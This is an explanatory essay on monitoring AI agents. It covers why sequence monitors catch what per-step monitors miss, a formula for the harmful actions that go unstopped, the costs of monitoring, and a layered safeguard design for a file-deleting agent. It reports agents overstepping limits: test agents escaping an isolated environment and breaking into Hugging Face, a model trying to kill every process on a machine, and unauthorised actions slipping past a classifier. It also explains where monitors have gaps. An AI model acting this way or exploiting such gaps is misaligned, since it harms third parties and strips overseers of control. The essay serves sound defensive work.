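A sequence of steps can be strong evidence even when each step is weak evidence. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves an agent working around a restriction, and a certain kind of step is twice as common in those sessions as in others. One such step raises the probability to about one in 500. If the steps are independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 50%. A monitor that judged each step separately would never put the probability above about one in 500.

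OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. That rating seems generous in one case, where the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine and did no harm only because the command timed out. Some of the improvement could also be chance, because the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay.

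A monitor that judges sequences of actions can't replace one that judges single actions, because some branches will already be deleted by the time a pattern of deletions is clear. The sequence monitor's input also includes much more of the agent's own account of its work, so that account has more chances to sway the verdict.

### Actions that no monitor saw

A miss rate describes only the actions that reach the monitor. If a share c of harmful actions reaches it, the monitor misses a share m of those, and people act on a share r of its alarms, the share of harmful actions that nobody stops is

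1 − c(1 − m)r.

With 90% coverage, a 10% miss rate and a response to half of the alarms, about 60% of harmful actions go ahead. Even if the monitor missed nothing, 55% would still go ahead.

The independent stress test of auto mode gives an example of poor coverage. Ji and colleagues attribute the classifier's high miss rate particularly to file edits that it didn't monitor. Their results imply, by subtraction, that 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, nearly half of the 115 misses.

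A far more serious failure occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking an internal test of their hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and largely didn't cover research runs like this one.

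Some monitoring did work. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to the test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, responders took a compromised internal service offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed two days later. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In the formula, c was low for the monitors that read reasoning, and r was low for the alarms that sounded.

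OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them in hindsight. The alarm of 27 June also shows that an alert doesn't necessarily stop anything.

Two of the changes deal with this directly. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in every run where a model has tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are also supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which makes the human layer fail-closed. In addition, the company is putting separate network restrictions around each agent's environment and around the wider cluster of machines, because the agents had escaped through a service that many environments shared.

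### The cost of monitoring everything

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, illustrate the difficulty of full monitoring with a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every step of reasoning and every use of a tool would cost too much to store and process, and the records would be spread over several companies that don't share them. People would also have to review the alarms. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alarms a day, 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. The bank's reviewers would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

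Monitoring takes up AI developers' resources too. thezvi quotes Sam Altman as saying OpenAI had shifted a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems.

Developers can reduce the computation monitoring takes by running a light check on all traffic and sending only suspicious cases to a heavier one, as Anthropic does with its probes and classifiers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this cut the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers from 23% to about 1%. As a hypothetical example, if the first check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to a second that would add 23% if run on everything, the total overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%. The second check can't catch what the first one misses, so developers have to set the first to flag too much.

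Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching monitoring to risk, with less for an agent that summarises meetings than for one that checks loan applications. Some critics argue that developers should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work against predicted failures and monitoring is for the rest. The Hugging Face incident supports both positions, since the agents got around restrictions through unknown weaknesses, and monitoring without the power to stop a run didn't help.

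### A design for an agent that deletes files

Suppose a team lets an agent delete old files and branches from shared storage. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that agents have too little information about the effects of their actions, and that there is too little control over those effects. It proposes building both into the file system. The following design starts with such a file system and adds monitors only for decisions the file system can't make.

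1. The storage keeps everything the agent deletes for 30 days, under an account the agent can't use. This layer comes first because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a mistake at the time. The separate account matters because PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. A fixed rule also refuses to delete release branches.

2. Before any deletion, an ordinary program lists what would disappear, who last changed each item and when. The list stops nothing by itself, but it gives every later reviewer facts that don't come from the agent.

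3. The programmer approves one plan, with the list attached and other people's recent work at the top. She knows what she meant by "old", and people reject plans far more often than single commands.

4. A second program compares each deletion with the approved list and blocks anything that isn't on it. An agent can depart from its plan, and this check is exact, so it needs no judgement.

5. A model from another developer reviews the deletions in a new context. It sees the programmer's request and the list but not the agent's explanations, and it can block a deletion that she has approved. It is there for the days when she approves without reading. Using another developer's model removes the shared weights, though probably not all of the shared errors.

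6. A monitor follows the whole session and pauses it if the agent keeps trying after a block, or deletes much more than usual. The reviewer of single deletions could miss both patterns.

7. Blocked deletions go to the person who last changed the file, with the reason for the block. If nobody answers, the file stays. The owner can remove a false alarm, and has less reason than the programmer to hurry the job along.

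8. The team plants a few wrong deletions every month, some obvious and some ambiguous, and records which layer stops each one. Without these records, it couldn't tell whether two layers always miss the same cases.

A rough calculation shows how much each part might contribute. Suppose the agent would make 100 wrong deletions. The programmer rejects plans that contain 30 of them, and the comparison with the approved list stops another 15. The remaining 55 are harder to catch, so the reviewing model misses 60% of them, or 33. The session monitor stops three. Of the 30 files deleted, the owners notice 28 within 30 days and restore them, and the team loses two for good.

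Those rates are guesses, but the retention period would still be the most valuable layer under most other rates, since without it the team would lose all 30. However, restoring a file doesn't undo an outage caused by its absence, and an owner on a long holiday may not notice in time that it's gone. The team should therefore base the period on how long people take to notice a loss, and practise restoring a file before the agent deletes its first one.
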